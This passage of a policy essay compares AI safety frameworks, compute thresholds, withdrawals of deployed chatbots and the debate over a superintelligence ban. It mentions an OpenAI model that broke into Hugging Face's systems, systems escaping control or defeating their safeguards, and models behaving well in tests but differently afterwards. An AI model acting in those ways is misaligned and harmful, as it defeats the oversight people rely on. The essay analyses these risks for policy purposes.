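Philosophers still disagree about where the puzzle goes wrong, but legislators handle it by drawing a line. Many countries let people vote at 18. Nobody thinks a person's judgement suddenly changes at that birthday, and 17 or 19 would work about as well, but 5 or 50 would not. The exact line is arbitrary within a range, but it is useful because elections need one. By this standard, the 2023 open letter only needed to show that GPT-4 was within the range of reasonable ceilings, not that it was the only possible one.

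Danger may also rise unevenly as models improve. A model that can do nine of the ten steps in a cyberattack may be of little use to an amateur, while a slightly better one can do the whole attack. The Intelligence Index doesn't measure danger, and under the Artificial Analysis scoring rules, a model can gain points by making up fewer answers. Particular dangerous abilities are a better basis for a threshold, and the companies have tried to base theirs on them.

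### Three company frameworks

The three main examples of company safety rules are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Each company lists abilities that would make a model dangerous and describes the safeguards it would then want. The companies began doing this voluntarily, but American states now build on it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that California's frontier AI law lets companies design their own risk management and has government bodies check their claims. The companies therefore have a large say in the baseline for judging their own models.

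| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities that trigger a duty | Helping to make chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by AI that people rely on; automating research | Helping to make biological or chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Helping to make weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; manipulation; speeding up AI research; evading oversight |
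| What the model is compared with | For new kinds of weapons, a world with only the AI of 2023; for research, the earlier pace of progress | For known biological or chemical weapons, the tools of 2021; for research, the company's position in 2024 | For misuse, a world without generative AI; for research, the historical pace |
| Effect of rivals' releases | Promises to delay apply only in certain competitive situations | The company may relax safeguards, under conditions | Similar models with weak safeguards make a release easier to justify |

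Anthropic has changed its rules the most. Earlier versions committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy, arguing that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't promise to follow alone.

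Anthropic still promises to delay development or release in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make that argument, and Anthropic must match their precautions. Neither promise applies if a competitor is close to having such a model but cannot make that argument. A pause would set Anthropic back most in that situation, which may also be when outsiders would most want one.

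GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that honesty about these limits is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic can also stop without having promised to. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company put off the release of its latest model by six weeks to improve its security, and that Amodei said the delay could be longer.

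Anthropic's policy also uses a historical comparison rather than a counterfactual one for its research threshold, which can be crossed if AI doubles the pace of AI progress. In July 2026 the company clarified that a constant or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace, but AI tools keep it steady. The tools have doubled the pace relative to what it would have been, but the threshold has not been crossed because progress is no faster than before.

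Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace is no sign of that. This is sensible while the shortage lasts. If it ended, the pace could double within months because the tools would already be in place.

OpenAI's safety rules set two capability levels. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. Until OpenAI has specified those safeguards, its rule is to "halt further development". The Critical level for hacking is not defined relative to a baseline year. A model can reach it by, for example, finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

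In August 2026 a model came close enough to test the rule:

- On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for a model called Astra. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls.
- On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in some training. Another OpenAI model had earlier broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The largest planned training run was still on hold.
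- On 28 August OpenAI restarted a large run that it had paused.
- On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release.
- On 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, as its *Safety overview* (2026) records.

OpenAI delayed valuable work because of the threshold and treated its own uncertainty as a reason for caution. Anthropic had faced a similar problem in February, when it wrote that ruling out that a model had crossed its research threshold was becoming harder and more subjective (Anthropic, 2026). It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

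But only 27 days passed between OpenAI's first warning and the release, and OpenAI decided for itself when the safeguards were sufficient. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, 2025) had argued that the framework does not oblige the company to adopt any safeguards. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. It was still rewriting the framework in mid-August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

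Some of OpenAI's evidence for Astra's safety was a comparison with an earlier model. In tests where people try to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The share that got through therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, or by a factor of almost five. That is a large improvement, but if each successful trick now gives an attacker something more than five times as dangerous, this layer of protection leaves people worse off than before. (OpenAI has other layers, including monitoring and limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.)

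Critical is also the top level in the 2025 framework, so a successor twice as good at hacking would get the same rating, and nothing in the framework would mark it as a further departure.

Google DeepMind comes closest to solving the problem of small steps. It decides whether a new version needs a full assessment by comparing it with the last version that had one, so small gains since then can together trigger another. In April 2026 it also added lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe, so some duties now begin earlier. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment of the update, welcomes these changes but criticises the company's continued reliance on its own judgement.

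The company uses one baseline to measure danger and another to decide whether the danger is acceptable. It measures how much a model helps criminals "relative to a baseline without generative AI". When it decides whether to release the model, it also considers what other public models can do. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the company reasons that "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low".

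### Marginal risk

*Marginal risk* is the risk that a model adds beyond that of existing tools. It seems to be the right thing for a company to measure when deciding about one release, because the company can change only what that release adds. Suppose a new model can explain how to grow a dangerous bacterium, and a free model that anyone can download explains it equally well. Withholding the new model would stop hardly any criminals and make life harder for biology students.

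When rivals already offer similar models, releasing another adds little risk of misuse, because a criminal could use a rival's model instead. This reasoning doesn't apply to the risk that a system acts against everyone's wishes, because a rival's system doesn't make the first one any safer. If two companies each run a system with an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2%. Google DeepMind seems to recognise this, since it lists rivals' models among its reasons for accepting a risk of misuse but leaves them out when it judges safeguards against misaligned behaviour.

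Even for misuse, the baseline changes with each release. Suppose each release makes a successful biological attack 20% more likely than it was with the tools already available, and companies consider any increase below 25% acceptable. After ten releases, the risk is about 6.2 times what it was at the start (1.2¹⁰), though no company has broken the rule and nobody has decided that a sixfold increase is acceptable. If the rule had instead been that the risk must not double compared with a world without AI, the fourth release would have broken it (1.2⁴ is about 2.07).

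Competition makes this worse, because each company can treat its competitors' latest releases as part of the status quo. As with the defence that "someone else will build it", each company can be right that its own release adds little risk, even though the releases together add a great deal.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that allows it to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done so, then announce the change, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

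These conditions are serious, but they don't stop the drift. If safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, and OpenAI were at 80 when a rival released a similar model at 40, OpenAI could drop to 41 and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk might prevent so large a drop, but the rival's release has already raised the level of risk against which OpenAI would measure any increase.

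Anthropic promises to say when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect its mission, must both approve. These rules make a sixfold increase in total risk harder to overlook, but they don't set a maximum.

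A fixed baseline such as OpenAI's 2021 baseline would set a limit, but it becomes less useful with time. Once every new model helps a novice more than the tools of 2021 did, the baseline no longer separates the more dangerous models from the rest. Testing also gets harder, because measuring what people could do with 2021 tools means keeping participants away from today's chatbots and from search engines that now answer questions with AI. It seems best to use a fixed baseline to limit the total added risk, and marginal risk to choose between releases that stay within that limit.

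### The EU's computing threshold

Legislators have mostly used computing power to decide which models need stricter rules. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) operations. Its developer must test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof.

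A threshold of 10²⁵ training operations is as arbitrary as a voting age, since a model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations is hardly more dangerous than one trained with 0.9 × 10²⁵. But a developer can estimate the figure before training starts and has little room to dispute it afterwards. A test of dangerous abilities measures what people fear more directly, but someone has to design it and interpret the results, and at present that is usually the developer.

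The computing threshold becomes outdated in two ways. To explain how it measures progress, Anthropic gives an example in which each year companies use three times as much computing power and need only a third as much for the same result. At those rates, a model that took 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in 2026 and 3.7 × 10²³ in 2027. Models far below the threshold would then have the abilities that worried legislators in 2024. A company whose largest model used a tenth of the threshold in 2024 would be close to it in 2026 and well over it in 2027, even if the company was still far behind the leaders.

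Legislators can't fix both problems by moving the threshold, because raising it to spare the companies that are behind would miss more of the small, capable models, while lowering it to catch those models would regulate many more developers. OpenAI pointed out another difficulty in its 2025 framework: advances in reasoning can produce new abilities with less training than before.

A review at fixed intervals avoids some of this, because nobody has to decide which release departed from the status quo. From 2024, Anthropic had to reassess its models after a fourfold increase in effective computing power (which counts better methods as well as more computing) or after six months of accumulated improvements. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months. At Google's pace in the autumn of 2026, a company would release about 7 to 15 models between reports. Anthropic therefore also requires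 a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has analysed publicly.

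## Attempts to withdraw AI systems already in use

Company safety rules mostly apply before a model's release. Afterward, people build habits, software and budgets around the model, which makes it harder to remove, a process called entrenchment. The Italian privacy regulator, OpenAI and the US government have each tried to withdraw an AI system that people were already using, with different results.

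### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, Garante Privacy, issued an urgent order against OpenAI on 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release. The order restricted OpenAI's use of personal data, and OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The authority's later decision in the case, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), cites among its reasons for the order that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people and that nothing checked users' ages, although the service was for people over 13.

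In April the regulator offered to suspend the restriction if OpenAI made certain changes by the end of the month (Garante Privacy, *ChatGPT*). OpenAI published clearer privacy notices, let people object to the use of their data for training, and asked users to confirm their age. It restored access on 28 April, after about four weeks.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied what programmers did during Italy's block on ChatGPT. They compared more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, in Italy, Austria and France. On a typical day, about 2.4% of the programmers who listed an employer published a new version of some software. In the first two working days of the block, that share fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about half, in Italy relative to the other countries. There was no significant difference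 over the next three working days. During the block, Italians also searched much more for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country.

Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that programmers had lost time looking for ways around the block and then found them. This is plausible, but the 50% figure is not robust. Total activity on GitHub did not fall, and programmers who listed no employer showed no effect. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimated the immediate loss of productivity at 8.7%. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) points out that programmers could also still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology. These studies can't show how Italians would have managed without AI, because few of those who wanted to use it had to go without.

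### The two removals of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Users protested, and within days the company brought the model back for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) said that some users needed "more time to transition key use cases" and preferred the older model. Others had grown attached to GPT-4o, which had a people-pleasing manner, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

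On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did not reverse the decision. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. But free users had not been able to choose it since August, and everyone else had to select it in place of the default. The figure therefore measures use under those conditions, and is weaker evidence of how many people would have missed the model. Some people tried to build their own versions, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

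Even after retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT, OpenAI did not withdraw the model completely. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says developers could keep using it through the company's API, which lets other software call the model. Business customers could keep it in their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to *Farewell, GPT-4o*, a blog post by the software vendor Context Studios.

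### Claude in the US Defense Department

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Most had to stop at once, but the department and some others had six months to phase it out.

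Some civilian agencies acted within hours. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and that the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The health department announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The military moved more slowly; on 5 March its chief information officer gave units 180 days, until 1 September, to withdraw Claude.

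The US Department of Defense missed its deadline for withdrawing Claude. On 11 September, officials expected to finish moving all classified work off Claude by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The department had stopped using Claude by early October. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a South Korean report that cites the BBC, blames the delay on Claude's presence in several systems, including Maven, a platform that sorts and analyses intelligence. *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (Qué!, 2026) says nobody has explained the delay.

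Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had declared it a supply-chain risk under two different laws. The courts differed on what counted as the status quo. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and struck down one of the designations in August as unlawful retaliation. She wrote that Anthropic's restrictions had been "the status quo for two years", during which the government had praised Claude and given the company a high security clearance. On that view, the department was demanding the change.

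The U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (2026) refused in April to suspend the other designation. The judges reasoned that a suspension would make the military keep dealing with an "unwanted vendor" during a war, which they called a "substantial judicial imposition". Their baseline was the department's freedom to choose its suppliers. But the department was still using Claude and had told Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. Anthropic pointed out this contradiction, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

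Neither court thought that the military's reliance on Claude obliged it to keep using the system. Judge Lin noted in the March *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* that even Anthropic agreed the department could stop using Claude.

| | ChatGPT in Italy | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Claude in the Defense Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The regulator, though OpenAI blocked access | OpenAI | The president and the secretary of war |
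| Notice to users | Almost none | None in August 2025, 15 days in 2026 | About six months |
| Alternatives | Workarounds, GitHub Copilot | Newer OpenAI models | Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI |
| Outcome | Back after four weeks, with changes | Back within days, then retired six months later | Gone about a month after the deadline |

### How entrenchment works

People get used to a particular system. GPT-4o's users had learned what to expect from it, and some liked its company. The protests had little to do with price, since users could switch to a newer model at no cost.

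Software is harder to change than habits because a company that builds a product on a model writes instructions for that model and tests the product with it, and has to repeat much of this work for a replacement. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* lets workplaces keep some older models for a limited time if their workflows rely on them. After the order against Anthropic, trade associations told Judge Lin that their members would have to re-engineer what they sold to the government, and that they didn't know what the rules required for anything Claude had helped to produce.

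Organisations also arrange staff and budgets around a supplier. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get its clearance for secret work, and in 2025 it won a two-year agreement with the department worth up to $200 million. A new supplier without clearance would also have to wait, which favours existing suppliers. The dependence also extends to contractors. The department had to write its ban into its agreements with other companies because some of them used Claude in their military work.

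All these obstacles could be overcome, partly because a similar product was available each time. The military also had practice in replacing models, because Anthropic can't update a deployed Claude model the way ordinary software companies update their programs. Each new version is a complete replacement that the department has to test. Withdrawing one product is a poor guide to withdrawing a whole level of capability, because if a government had banned every model as good as Claude, the department could not have turned to OpenAI or Google.

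### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge (1980) described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology*. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee which changes it will need. By the time its harms are clear, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. He gave the example of an early British commission on the motor car, whose members thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. Shaping towns and roads differently would have cost little then, but the members did not know it was needed.

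Italy's regulator acted early, and its block did little lasting damage to programmers' work. But as Collingridge would predict, the regulator could object only to problems that were visible four months after release, such as false statements and missing age checks. OpenAI acted later and knew more, though it learned how much some people cared about GPT-4o only by withdrawing it.

The dilemma is less severe if people can learn about a technology before depending on it, for example by testing it with a few users. Collingridge recommended choices that are easy to correct later. In AI, this could mean requiring hospitals to keep a second supplier or to practise working without the system. Such rules cost money every year and may never prove useful, but they prevent a hospital from discovering during an emergency that it can't switch the system off.

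The period when today's chatbots could be withdrawn easily is ending. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December. In a Gallup survey covering the third quarter, 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. Dependence is therefore much less common than use, since someone who uses a chatbot twice a year would hardly notice its removal.

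### What people would demand to give up a chatbot

Economists can measure the value of a chatbot by asking what people would pay to get it or what they would accept to give it up. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *What is Generative AI Worth?*. In March 2026 they offered each of about 1,900 American users a random sum between $1 and $500 to go without all AI chatbots for a month. From the share who accepted each sum, they estimated that the average user would need $124.50 to do so, up from $98 in July 2025. The median was only about $11, but 12% refused even $500.

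This pattern helps explain the return of GPT-4o. A system may matter little to most of its users but a great deal to a few, who will protest its withdrawal. The same pattern makes the mean and median produce very different totals. At the mean of $124.50 a month, chatbots are worth $172 billion a year to American users. If everyone valued them at the median, the total would be about $16 billion.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked how much money users would accept to give up access, because users already had it and possession was therefore the baseline. Asking what people would pay for access usually gives a smaller sum. Only a quarter of the people in their survey had a paid subscription, though many of the others may have found the free versions good enough. In *Will consumers pay for generative AI tools?*, an undated survey by the market research company Suzy, 37% of users said they would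 probably buy an AI tool and 78% said they would be upset to lose one. These figures only hint at the gap, because saying you would be upset doesn't put a price on the loss. A better test would ask similar users of the same chatbot what they would pay for access and what they would accept to give it up.

The gap between the two prices is well known for other goods. Economists call it the *endowment effect*, which *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces to a 1980 paper by Richard Thaler. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), people who had just received a coffee mug wanted about $7 to sell it, while people choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at about $3. Both groups would go home with either a mug or cash, so the difference came from whether they thought of the mug as already theirs.

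People may demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, for three reasons. First, they feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, which is related to status quo bias. Second, they can pay only what they can afford, but can demand any amount. Third, people who have used something for a long time may have reorganised their lives around it. A translator who has taken on twice as many clients because of a chatbot would lose some of them without it, and her high price reflects that loss. The mug owners had owned their mugs for only a few minutes, too short a time to come to depend on them.

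The gap can reverse a decision about the same product. Suppose a chatbot feature does $30 of harm to other people per user each month. People who don't have it would pay $20 a month to get it, and people who have it would demand $50 a month to give it up. A regulator who weighs costs against benefits before the release would forbid the feature, because the harm exceeds the $20 people would pay, but one who does so afterwards would keep it, because the harm is less than the $50 users would demand. After the release, anyone who wants the feature removed has to prove more than $50 of harm instead of more than $20.

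### From "in wide use" to "must be kept"

The translator's lost clients are a reason to weigh the harm removal causes, but they are not evidence that releasing the chatbot was a good idea. Millions of cars once ran on leaded petrol, and a sudden ban would have stranded their owners, so governments phased it out over years. The lead was just as poisonous despite the owners' dependence on the petrol. Dependence usually matters more for deciding how to withdraw a product, including how much notice to give and what to replace it with, than for deciding whether to withdraw it.

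People may also depend on a product only because others use it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn et al., 2023) found that American students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while others stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave. A student who uses a chatbot to keep up with her classmates might answer the same way. The effect is probably weaker for chatbots, because they are more useful than a social network to a person on her own. Still, Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked each person about giving up chatbots while others kept them, and a ban would apply to everyone.

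Companies can create dependence on purpose. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to federal agencies for $1. Introductory discounts are a normal business practice, and the agencies benefited from the low price. But if wide use were enough to show that a system must stay, a company could make its product permanent by giving it away before anyone had time to object. Courts avoid a similar problem by restoring the last state of affairs that neither side disputed.

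Dependence can be a reason to withdraw a system. The Washington judges noted that the military relied on Anthropic for regular updates to Claude. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that in September the majority accepted the government's fear that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down mid-operation. Judge Lin had found that Anthropic couldn't shut down a deployed model, so the fear seems poorly founded in this case. But the reasoning is sound, because a supplier's failure can do more damage when an army or a hospital depends heavily on it.

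### Stronger systems that nobody uses yet

No habits, contracts or software depend on a model that no one has trained. If a company decides not to train it, users keep the models they have. The price that people demand to give up today's chatbots therefore does not measure what they would lose if the next one never came. A more natural measure would be what they would pay for the improvement.

Defenders of continued development can reply that people already depend on future models. Investors have planned around the trend, builders and power companies have hired staff to supply new data centres, and some customers have bought a service they expect to get better. If development stopped, share prices might fall sharply, and even people who had never used a chatbot could lose part of their pensions.

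A fair case for a halt has to count these losses. But investors took a known risk for a possible profit, whereas a patient in a hospital that runs on AI may not have chosen to rely on it. Giving investors' expectations the same weight as existing use would also let companies shift the burden of proof by announcing plans and raising money. In April, the Washington judges accepted that Anthropic might permanently lose a lot of money, and still gave more weight to the military's freedom to choose. They could call that loss "relatively contained" because it fell on one company, but a halt would affect the whole industry.

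The period in which nobody depends on a new model can also be very short. Anthropic announced limited access to its Mythos model on 7 April 2026. Judge Lin cites news reports from around mid-April that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy it. The department was supposed to be removing Anthropic's products at the time.

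## The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence and the 2026 bills in Congress

A government can most easily stop an AI system before anyone has built it, because nobody depends on it yet. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, a technology that does not yet exist. The ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that development "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and public figures from the political left and right.

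### What would lift the prohibition

The 2023 open letter asked companies to stop at GPT-4, and left it unclear whether a date or a level of confidence would end the pause. The 2025 statement sets a far higher limit and no date. Companies could keep improving AI as long as they stopped short of superintelligence. The signatories therefore apply a no-change baseline only to the absence of superintelligence.

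The words "not lifted before" make the two conditions necessary for ending the ban, but not sufficient. Even if both were met, a legislature would still have to repeal it. Superintelligence would stay illegal if scientists disagreed, if voters objected, or if Congress never voted on repeal. Scientists would also have to agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely, not only that it can be. A researcher who thinks a careful laboratory could build it safely, but expects a careless one to build it first, would have to disagree.

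The signatories did not specify how broad the consensus has to be. AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction differ widely. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this disagreement as a reason why the state may not restrict AI, but under the statement it would keep the ban in force.

People also signed for different reasons, according to Max Tegmark, the institute's president. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, worried that losing control of AI would threaten national security. Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders objected to a future in which workers live on handouts, and religious leaders feared for human dignity. Evidence that superintelligence is controllable might satisfy Mullen, but it would not reassure someone worried about wages. The requirement of public support gives those people a say too, which makes the ban much harder to lift.

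### Tegmark and Ball on who should prove what

In late 2025, Tegmark defended the statement in a debate with Dean Ball, who had helped write the White House's AI Action Plan (Cognitive Revolution, *Superintelligence*). Tegmark said that anyone who rejects the statement must think companies should be allowed to build superintelligence without scientific agreement or public support. This follows logically, but such a person may still want tests, licences or liability. Ball, for example, supported California's frontier AI law. Tegmark also said that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That figure seems to include everyone who did not choose the fastest option in the institute's poll, even people who would let companies develop superintelligence through normal business processes.

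Ball's first objection was that a ban needs a legal definition of superintelligence. He imagined a future GPT-7 that solves the outstanding problems of mathematics, speeds up science and reasons about law better than any lawyer. He saw nothing inherently dangerous in such a system, but a ban might well forbid it.

Tegmark answered that the law doesn't need to define superintelligence. Legislators could list the harms that society won't accept, such as helping terrorists to make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and a company would have to persuade independent experts that its system won't cause them. If it couldn't persuade them, it would have to come back when it could. He said the United States already treats medicines, aircraft and restaurants this way, but has fewer regulations on superintelligence than on sandwiches.

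His main example was thalidomide, a medicine for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He put the toll at more than 100,000 American babies, but the drug actually harmed roughly 10,000 babies worldwide and very few in the United States. The real history supports him better than his own version, because the US Food and Drug Administration never approved thalidomide for morning sickness. Its reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence of safety, and the company could not sell the drug in the meantime. She did not have to predict the birth defects, which shows that putting the burden of proof on the developer can protect people from harms that nobody has thought of.

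Ball did not want to abolish the Food and Drug Administration, but he thought it showed the problems with requiring approval in advance. Its rules are based on the assumption that a disease is much the same in everyone, so they require large trials that measure average results. Researchers now think that many cancers differ from patient to patient and need personalized treatments, which are hard to test in such trials. Changing the rules is hard because the people who run the trials earn money from them.

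Ball preferred to regulate AI as Americans have usually regulated technology, with companies releasing a product, courts dealing with the harm, and governments eventually turning experience into standards. He expected this to take a decade or more, and when Tegmark asked whether the standards might come after superintelligence, Ball said "maybe, yes". He accepted that lawsuits cannot deal with the worst cases, since a company that caused $100 trillion of damage could never pay for it. Tegmark thought that learning from mistakes had worked for fire and cars, but that nobody would regulate hydrogen bombs this way.

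Ball and Tegmark each put the burden of proof on the other side. Ball said that any system of advance approval carries a "high burden of proof", which AI's critics had not met. Tegmark put the burden on companies. The two positions are compatible, because Ball was talking about what critics should have to show to pass a law, and Tegmark about what developers should have to show once the law exists.

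Ball has changed his mind before in response to evidence of danger. In 2024 he opposed a California bill on catastrophic risks because he doubted that the next models would help anyone make a biological weapon. Later that year OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons step by step, and its results in biology and hacking persuaded him that some regulation was needed. He said nobody had shown a comparable mechanism for human extinction. He put the chance of extinction at about 0.01%, though he later wrote that he had made up the number on the spot. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at more than 90% if companies are allowed to release superintelligence without prior approval.

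Ball also predicted that no leading company would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide would not have released their drug either if they had known what it did.

### When a duty to prove safety amounts to a ban

Mowshowitz had complained that the 2023 letter's condition was close to a ban. The same objection applies to the 2025 statement:

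1. Nobody may build superintelligence until there is good evidence that it will be safe.
2. Nobody knows what that evidence would look like.
3. So no developer can produce it.
4. So the condition works as a ban, whatever its supporters call it.

Ball argued that the ban would become permanent, because researchers can't find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it and studying them in a controlled setting. If the law forbids this, nobody will ever learn what good evidence of safety looks like. An exception for an approved group would give that group a monopoly, perhaps a worldwide one, which he also considered dangerous.

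The argument is clearly sound if "evidence" means proof that nothing will go wrong. No industry could provide such proof, and Ball pointed out that aviation regulators don't ask a manufacturer to prove that its plane won't crash. They ask for narrower facts, such as whether the metal in a turbine blade meets a technical standard. He doubted that anyone could list the equivalent facts for a system that can do almost anything.

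Tegmark's answer for most AI was to require more evidence for more dangerous systems. Regulators would sort systems into four classes, much as they apply stricter rules to opioids than to cough medicine. The maker of a translation program would have to provide very little evidence, since a faulty one might embarrass someone, while the maker of a system that designs DNA would have to provide much more. This would answer the objection for nearly all AI products, but the objection would still apply in full to the top class.

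Grading also requires someone to decide which dangers count. Ball said he would not be worried if the nine justices of the Supreme Court had to vote in public on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, though he would not support such a law. He expected real politics to produce a broader test. For example, a panel that included union representatives and had to decide whether a model was good for the economy might reject a useful model because it would replace some workers. Tegmark accepted that this could happen, and said he would be happy to start by requiring only a numerical case that the system won't overthrow the US government.

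A numerical case of this kind is a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Tegmark's model was the nuclear reactor, whose builder has to calculate that a meltdown will happen less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody could establish that by trial and error, because as a rule of thumb it would take about 30,000 years of operation without a meltdown to be 95% confident. The world's reactors have run for roughly 20,000 years in total, and several have melted down.

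Engineers therefore estimate the risk from the failure rates of the parts. Suppose a cooling system fails once in 100 years, and its backup fails on one in every 100 occasions when it is needed. Both then fail together about once in 10,000 years, as long as they fail for unrelated reasons. That assumption may not hold for AI, because a system working against its safeguards might get past both in the same way. If the backup failed on half the occasions when the main safeguard did, both would fail together once in 200 years, fifty times as often. And if the system could behave well during tests and differently afterwards, as Barnett fears, even the figures for the separate parts would be unreliable. A safety case sets out the form that developers' evidence should take, but for superintelligence they may still have no evidence to include.

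Tegmark was willing to accept that result. He thought nobody could yet make a safety case for superintelligence, which would be "just fine" because waiting 20 years to do it properly is better than rushing and losing everything. In the meantime, companies would keep making medical tools and driverless cars.

This is the most honest reply, because its supporters admit that the condition is a ban for now and defend the ban. They must then show that the danger justifies the delay. Suppose superintelligence would prevent a tenth of the deaths that other AI tools could not prevent. Under Barnett's test, described earlier, a 20-year delay would then have to lower the chance of extinction by about 1.5 percentage points. If Tegmark's estimate is anywhere near right, that threshold is easy to meet. If Ball's 0.01% is right, even removing the whole risk would justify a delay of only about seven weeks.

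Tegmark's comparisons may not support the statement he was defending. A drug company can make an unapproved drug and test it on volunteers, and needs approval only to sell it, but the signatories want to prohibit development itself. Drug regulators also don't require strong public support before approving a medicine. Ball said at the end that Tegmark had spent little time defending the ban the signatories had asked for.

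Tegmark's comparison with *gain-of-function research*, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous to study them, fits better. Some of this work needs prior approval and a special laboratory. Similar rules for AI would let researchers learn what good evidence looks like, but they would also create the small approved group that Ball fears. The rules would work only if the laboratory could contain the AI systems it was studying.

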